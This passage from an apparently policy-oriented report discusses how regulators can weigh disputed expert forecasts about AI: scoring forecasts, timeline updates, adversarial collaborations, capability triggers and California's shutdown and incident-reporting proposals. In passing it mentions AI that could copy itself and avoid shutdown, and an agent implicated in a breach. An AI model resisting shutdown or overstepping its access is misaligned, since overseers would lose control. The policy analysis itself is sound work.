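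SB 53 also does not cover external evaluators who work in a developer's offices. They may see as much as the safety staff, but they are not employees, and a contract may limit what they can say. California could extend the clause to contractors and registered auditors, and let them take redacted evidence to the Attorney General when they believe it shows a serious danger.

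## Drawing on experts who disagree

Experts can read the same records and disagree about what they mean, as METR warned in November about its own assessment of Anthropic's research. Regulators can combine evidence with expert judgement through written reviews, forecasting panels, and joint studies by researchers who disagree.

### Reviews of the evidence

In an evidence review, experts read the published research on a subject and judge how well it supports each conclusion. One such review, the International AI Safety Report, began with an agreement between governments at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a team of researchers writes it. About 30 countries and several international bodies nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the chair and writers control the final text. Governments have more power over reviews of climate science,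 because they approve the main summaries from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line.

The International AI Safety Report usually records disagreement in words rather than numbers. The 2025 edition, for instance, says that some experts thought losing control of AI was implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but took it seriously because the harm could be so severe. A regulator cannot tell from this how many experts held each view, or what probability they meant by "likely". The IPCC assigns numbers to such words, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%.

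The United Nations General Assembly created a newer scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They are to write one summary a year that is relevant to policy but does not recommend policies. The members are unlikely to agree on everything, and if they settle on wording vague enough for everyone to accept, readers will not see the disagreement. Printing the range of members' estimates beside each contested finding would help.

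### Scoring forecasts

Forecasters give a probability for a specific event by a specific date, so others can later check their accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Forecasters get their best expected score under this formula by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance. If they report 30%, their expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If they report 10% to seem more decisive, it worsens to 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25.

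A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Over many questions, analysts can check whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about a fifth of the events they rate at 20% happen. The Brier score, where lower is better, is poor at separating small probabilities. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998 and one who gave it 1% scores 0.980, although the second rated it ten times as likely. Analysts also can't score forecasts about 2100 in time for anyone to use the results.

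### How accurate the forecasters have been

The Forecasting Research Institute has run several projects that compare subject experts with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. In 2022, 169 people took part in its tournament on threats to humanity. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

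By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, so a regulator could not have corrected the error by averaging their forecasts. A regulator also could not tell from the scores which group to trust about 2100.

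The institute now runs a larger panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes its monthly surveys about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff at policy institutes. According to Aigazine, they expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from 4.1%, and gave a 23% chance that progress would be rapid enough by then for AI to outperform people at software engineering and make major medical advances on its own. The coding part of that scenario already looks close, since METR found in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

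A panel's median can hide disagreement. If 277 experts all answer between 15% and 25%, the median might be 20%. It could also be 20% if 130 of them answer 2%, 130 answer 60%, and the other 17 answer 20%. Regulators should therefore ask for the full distribution of answers.

### A forecast that changed with the evidence

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its early predictions with events and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. The group had therefore overestimated the pace of progress, which the tournament's participants had underestimated.

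The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts several times in 2026. One milestone it forecasts is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

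The change in November was much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance of its arrival before 2029. Now all the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

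Their most important evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical pace, with perhaps 80% of the current acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with 2^0.8. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then used several methods to predict when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

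| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
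| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of these methods rely on the same information about Anthropic. If that information is misleading, those methods will all give wrong results.

METR's estimate is also uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI again accounts for 80% of it, AI's contribution is about 1.3 instead of 1.7, which would have surprised the forecasters much less. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck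 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Other close observers were more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and suspects that many people are reacting to evidence they should have accepted months ago. Lifland and colleagues also call for an urgent pause or slowdown. That recommendation depends on further judgements about safety and security, so a regulator can take the forecast seriously without accepting the need for a pause or slowdown.

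### When opponents work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views agree on a method and look for what divides them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 participants in April and May 2023. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at the study's funder and by members of the effective altruism movement. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts.

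The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk, so the fall was not mainly the result of persuasion.

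The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds, most of which would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the disagreement between a typical pair from opposite groups by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

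Sceptics would respond most to demonstrations of AI seeking power or to new lethal technologies, while the concerned group cared more about progress in making AI safe. Neither group gave much weight to evidence about AI's near-term economic effects, so better employment statistics, however useful for labour policy, would probably not settle their disagreement.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would almost certainly surpass people at most economically valuable mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were fairly similar, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. One participant thought that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the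 same policy response as a 25% chance.

The study had 22 hand-picked participants, so it cannot show what experts in general think, and it took place when AI was far weaker. But its main result may not be unusual. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that the answer was complicated.

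### Why shared evidence need not bring agreement

Suppose one person thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true and another thinks 40%. Both then see evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by four. The first person's odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%. The second person's go from 2:3 to 8:3, or about 73%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from 30 percentage points to about 42.

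Further evidence of the same strength, if independent, would eventually bring them together:

| Pieces of evidence | Person who started at 10% | Person who started at 40% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| 1 | 31% | 73% | 42 |
| 2 | 64% | 91% | 27 |
| 3 | 88% | 98% | 10 |

This assumes they agree on how strong the evidence is. If the first person thinks the evidence is only 1.5 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, they move from 10% to 14%, and the gap after one piece of evidence is 58 points.

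*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, under which perfectly rational people must reach the same conclusion if they start from the same probabilities and all know each other's conclusions and rationality. The theorem does not apply to the groups in the institute's study, because they started from different probabilities and assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought of the many species that died out after humans arrived.

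### Questions that could separate the views

A question helps settle a dispute when the two theories predict different answers. Suppose people agree that an event has an 80% chance if one theory is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If the event happens, it changes their estimates as much as the evidence above did. If it doesn't, the person who gave the theory a 10% chance drops to about 3%, and the person who gave it 40% drops to about 14%. If an event with a 95% chance under the theory and a 90% chance otherwise happened, it would barely change either estimate, even if it were widely reported.

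*AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* disagree about the future of AI, but writers from both sides published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025 about what they agreed on. Both sides expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks soon, so another record score will do little to show which view is right. They also agreed that governments should build the capacity to track AI development and watch for a secret, very rapid acceleration of it inside a company.

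A measured acceleration would be strong evidence for part of the *AI 2027* view, but would not refute the other side by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that their main argument holds even if AI improves itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the technology. In their view, benefits and risks appear when people put AI to use, not when companies develop it. Three questions would test the disagreement more directly:

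- If a company's research speeds up greatly, do AI's effects outside the company also speed up, or do delays such as clinical trials and slow changes in organisations persist?
- Can AI agents finish open-ended projects, such as original research, well enough that expert reviewers who don't know who did the work accept the results?
- Do models that companies use only internally cause serious harm? The Hugging Face breach suggests that they can cause some, though the two sides could argue about whether an agent with internet access is already in use.

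Each question needs a deadline, a measure and a judge. For example, "greatly" might mean a doubling of research speed in a year, measured by METR's method. Both sides should write down in advance what probability they give to each answer and how that answer would change their views. Otherwise, either side could decide afterwards that it had expected the result.

### What evidence reaches US regulators

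A US federal agency that proposes a rule generally has to invite and consider public comments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

Businesses were the largest group of commenters but cited relatively little. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while a university comment of the same length had nearly ten. Government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations also cited more than businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

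Citation counts are only a rough measure of evidence. A company could describe a valuable internal test without citing anything, and a university could cite ten weak papers. Tran and colleagues also did not study how commenters used their sources or whether the citations influenced regulators.

About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. This is understandable in a fast-moving field, but it leaves officials to check more of the work themselves. Many commenters also cited their own organisations' work, and 38 of them, including civil society groups, businesses, universities and trade associations, made 55% of these self-citations. An official who reads comments from different groups may therefore see the same few organisations' findings several times. A regulator could ask commenters to declare which sources they produced or paid for, then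 look for research that nobody had cited.

### Telling whether uncertainty has narrowed

Regulators can see whether experts' views are converging only if they ask the same people the same question more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the first question its panel has answered twice, originally in the summer of 2025. A regulator should compare how far apart the experts are, and how wide a range each one gives, between rounds, using only the people who answered both times.

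Agreement can come from copying as well as from evidence. In the 2023 study, participants' views depended heavily on whether their peers would change their minds. Experts should therefore give their estimates privately before they see anyone else's, and explain why they made any later changes.

A single probability does not express some kinds of ignorance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you haven't seen. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. If you look at one of the unseen sides, the range narrows to between 1/6 and 3/6 if that side is blank, or between 2/6 and 4/6 if it has a star. AI experts could likewise give lower and upper limits for a probability and say which facts would narrow the range.

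Narrower ranges are an improvement only if they are accurate. Suppose experts give 20 ranges and say each has a 90% chance of containing the right answer. About 18 should contain it. If only 12 do, the experts were overconfident, and the regulator should widen their next set of ranges.

Finally, the regulator should check whether the remaining disagreement affects its decision. In the earlier hypothetical case, the break-even point was 37.5%. If the experts' estimates narrow from 10–70% to 30–45%, they still fall on both sides of that point, so the experts still disagree about whether the rule is worthwhile.

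## Deciding when the evidence is enough to act

When experts still disagree about whether a rule is worthwhile, officials can always order one more study. Each delay may be reasonable on its own, but ten delays of six months add up to five years. To avoid this, a regulator can settle five things before the results come in: what it will observe, what level calls for action, who judges whether the result has reached that level, what the government will then do, and when it will review the arrangement. A trigger is an observable result that starts a policy response stated in advance.

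Unless the level is fixed, officials can call any result worrying but not quite worrying enough. The rule should state the response, because otherwise the result may lead only to a meeting. The review date also protects businesses, because it ends a rule that is no longer justified. The regulator should decide what happens if the judge cannot tell whether a model has reached the level, because if nothing happens, a developer gains from making its models hard to test.

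### If-then commitments

AI developers already make promises of this kind. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. For example, it might promise not to release a model that gives beginners substantial help with biological weapons until outside testers have failed to get past the safeguards. People who disagree about whether models will ever have that ability can still agree on the promise, because it requires little of the company if no model ever does.

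Anthropic adopted such a policy in September 2023, and 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable. In May 2025 Anthropic responded cautiously to an unclear result by applying stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

But a company that sets its own threshold can also change it, as Anthropic did in August 2026. Its models may also cross the threshold before anyone agrees that they have, as METR suspected Anthropic's July models had done. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, so OpenAI's commitment depends partly on what its competitors do.

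Governments can also put if-then commitments into law. In 2025 a committee of the California State Assembly amended SB 53 to make developers disclose when a model passed one of their capability thresholds and what they did in response, but the bill still let developers set the thresholds.

Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. An unclear result would then count against the developer, because the model would stay off the market until someone resolved the doubt.

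Thresholds sometimes need to change, since a test may turn out to be faulty. A regulator could allow changes only before the next round of testing and publish results under both the old and new thresholds for a year. Anyone could then see whether a model passed only because the threshold changed.

### How early a trigger has to be

A trigger set at the point of danger comes too late if the response takes time. Suppose a regulator thinks AI agents will need new safeguards once their time horizon reaches 160 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work for a skilled person. If horizons double every d months and a rule takes L months to bring in, the regulator has to start when the horizon reaches:

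trigger = 160 / 2^(L/d)

At METR's November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months, models' time horizons would double 3.3 times, or grow roughly tenfold, during the 12 months it takes to make a rule. To have a rule in place by the time models reach 160 hours, regulators would therefore have to start when models reach about 16 hours. Public models have already passed that trigger, with time horizons of up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, they will reach 160 hours in late August 2027, more than three months before a rule begun in December 2026 would be in place.

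| Time needed to bring in the rule | Trigger if horizons double every 3.6 months | Trigger if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90 hours | 119 hours |
| 6 months | 50 hours | 88 hours |
| 12 months | 16 hours | 49 hours |
| 24 months | 1.6 hours | 15 hours |

The calculation assumes that growth stays steady. If AI speeds up AI research and the doubling time falls to 2.4 months, the trigger for a 12-month rule drops to 5 hours. If growth slows to its earlier doubling time of seven months, public models are still well short of the trigger. The calculation also uses public models, so if companies' internal models are three months ahead, the trigger should be about 9 hours.

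It also assumes that METR's software tasks are a good guide to danger, and that something important happens at 160 hours. Nobody knows whether 160 hours is the true danger point, but being wrong by a factor of two changes the timing by only 3.6 months. If the true danger point is 320 hours, the trigger doubles to 32 hours, which public models will reach before the end of December 2026 on the same trend.

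Regulators who base a trigger on a noisy measurement also have to specify whether it applies to the best estimate or to a limit of the confidence interval. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The best estimate would not have met a 16-hour trigger, but the upper limit would have. Regulators can reasonably use the upper limit when the response imposes little burden, such as a request for more tests, but they need stronger evidence for a restriction that imposes a heavy one.

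Shortening the lead time is the most useful change a government can make. A legislature can do this by passing a rule in advance and leaving it dormant until an agency activates it. If activation takes one month instead of 12, the trigger rises from 16 hours to about 130, and the regulator has much longer to learn before it has to commit.

### A second trigger for jobs

Officials can infer little about employment from a time horizon, so a government worried about jobs needs another trigger. One proposal is a dashboard that links indicators of capability, adoption and effects. For example, if AI is replacing junior staff, officials would expect it to get better at those workers' tasks first, then employers to use it more, then hiring to fall, and finally employment to fall. If hiring falls in occupations where few employers use AI, officials should look for another cause.

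Combining indicators also reduces false alarms. Suppose a government tracks hiring, employment and wages for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, compared with other occupations. Each indicator has an 80% chance of detecting a real problem in a given quarter and a 10% chance of giving a false alarm when there is none. If their errors are independent, the choice of rule has a large effect:

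| Indicators that must pass their threshold | Chance of detecting a real problem | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99% | 27% |
| At least two of three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three indicators is a good compromise here, though even a 3% false alarm rate each quarter means about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In practice the indicators' errors would not be independent, because a recession or a fault in a shared payroll database could affect all three at once. At least one indicator should therefore come from a different source.

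The response should fit the problem. For example, one indicator past its threshold could start a special survey of employers, and two could start subsidies for firms that take on trainees. The two triggers might then look like this:

| | Capability trigger | Jobs trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Longest time horizon of any model, including internal ones | Hiring, employment and wages of young workers in exposed occupations |
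| Threshold | Best estimate of 16 hours | Two of the three indicators past their set levels |
| Judge | Testers whom the regulator appoints | Statistical agency |
| Response | Start bringing in the safeguards rule | Start subsidies for trainees |
| Review | After six months | After one year |

### What helps in most futures

Some measures do not have to wait for a trigger, because they would help however AI develops. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide policies for resilience into four groups, the first three of which meet this test. The first protects society against shocks in general, for example by supporting a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the ability to respond, through research, technical expertise in government and international cooperation. The third includes early-warning systems, legal protection for researchers and encouragement for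 defenders to use AI. The fourth, which includes promoting competition and open-weight models, would not help in every future. The 2026 guide for policymakers from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, also favours measures that would help in most futures.

A government can often justify such measures without forecasting AI. Suppose better backups would cost a hospital system £5 million a year and halve its losses from cyberattacks. The backups are worthwhile if those losses would otherwise exceed £10 million a year. If ordinary criminals already cost the hospitals £12 million a year, officials don't need to know how much AI will add.

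Resilience also moves protection closer to the harm. A developer may not be able to tell whether a request for a polite email to a bank's customers comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can see that the message links to a fake website. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect defences at this later stage to work better than limits on the model against many kinds of misuse.

This approach is less convincing for harms that spread quickly or cannot be undone. If defences stop 99% of attacks and criminals make 200 attempts, there is still an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. A bank can absorb one fraud, but a single release of an engineered disease could be a catastrophe. If cases doubled every five days, one infection would become about a million in 100 days, an extraordinarily short time to develop a vaccine. Better hospitals and vaccine factories would reduce deaths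 but would not prevent the outbreak.

Stolen model weights are another example, because a government cannot recover every copy. Outsiders also cannot easily build defences against an acceleration in AI research inside a company if they learn of it months later. In these cases, a government needs a way to prevent the event as well as limit the damage. A dormant power is a reasonable complement to resilience because it imposes little burden until a government uses it, although developers may change their plans in anticipation.

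### California's change of course

California is an early test of whether a government that starts by gathering evidence will go on to act. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. In his veto letter he nevertheless agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". SB 53, the disclosure law he signed a year later, left out both requirements.

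On 18 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules within about eight weeks. The agencies had to consider outside evaluation, emergency shutdown and reporting of incidents where developers lose control of their models, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). The order did not itself require a shutdown mechanism, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes.

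The Governor of California released the recommendations on 18 November. They include several details listed in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026):

| | SB 53 | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developers write their own frameworks | State sets baseline standards |
| Outside testing | Not required | Required during training, development and use |
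| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours, for more kinds of incident |
| Emergency shutdown | Not required | Developers show they can shut models down; state can order it |
| AI that does AI research | No specific duty | Disclosure of the computing power used; state power to impose a cap |
| Whistleblowers | Certain employees | Also contractors and former employees |

Under the proposal, the state could cap recursive self-improvement once automated research created a material risk of catastrophe, but the report says, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." Campaigners reply in AI Special Session's *Newsom* that it may be too late by the time the danger is clear.

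None of this is law yet. On 7 December, legislators introduced two bills based on the report. Mowshowitz (2026) describes and supports both in *RTFB*. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, place outside evaluators inside companies and lower the computing threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that leading developers use for AI research, and the government could adjust the limits over time. It would also make those developers wait before using a new model for that research. Newsom leaves office in January, but Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

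### What drove the change

Little of the evidence seems to have come through SB 53. At a hearing in August, a state emergency official said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local. The details came from OpenAI and from outside investigators, to whom OpenAI gave limited access. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded, and they could study only 18 days of activity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

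The state's two yearly reports under the law, one on incidents and one on the law's thresholds, were also not due until 2027. But the agency that receives confidential reports helped prepare the November recommendations, so the confidential reports may have influenced them in ways outsiders cannot see.

In his announcement, Governor Newsom cited public incidents, fears about recursive self-improvement and the lack of federal oversight. Politics probably affected the timing and the tone. Newsom is a likely presidential candidate and used the announcement to attack President Trump. The White House has since set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. Industry opposition had also weakened. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but called for a stronger SB 53 after the breach, and Anthropic's chief executive publicly supported outside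 monitoring.

These causes are hard to separate, because the incidents also changed the politics. A rough test is whether California would have acted in the autumn of 2026 without each one. It probably would have acted without SB 53's reports, but probably not without the incidents.

Supporters of the evidence-first approach can still claim some success. Newsom's office says SB 53 was always meant to change as threats evolved. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law "a critical first step", and Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar case. The law gave California legal definitions, an office to receive reports and a text to amend. The breach then exposed a specific gap, and within four months of the August hearing legislators had a bill to close it. The state also chose to keep the cap in reserve, as a government that still wants to learn might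 do.

The counterargument is that California learned of the breach from companies that chose to disclose it and researchers who happened to look, not through its own system. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruder, SB 53 would not have revealed it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had already warned that the law had no systematic way to check compliance.

Some of the gaps were deliberate. A California Legislature analysis lists amendments that limited certain reportable incidents to those that caused harm and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The November proposals would largely reverse both changes and restore the audits and shutdown requirement from SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would, very roughly, have brought state policy forward by two years. That is a guess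 about a bill that never became law, but it gives a sense of how much time the state may have lost by waiting.

California is good evidence that a government can tighten its rules in steps, but only weak evidence that it can rely on a disclosure law to decide when to take the next step. Nobody had set in advance what would trigger tighter rules, so the state acted when incidents became public and alarming. Fortunately, nobody reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face breach.

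The proposed cap could have the same problem, because officials could argue for months about whether a risk was "material". California could instead tie the cap to a measurement, such as AI research at any company running at twice its historical pace. METR's best estimate already put Anthropic at about that pace, though with wide uncertainty, so the cap would start at once if the state accepted that estimate. With a threshold of three times the historical pace, the state would have a little more time to learn, but would need to be ready to act when the next measurement came in.
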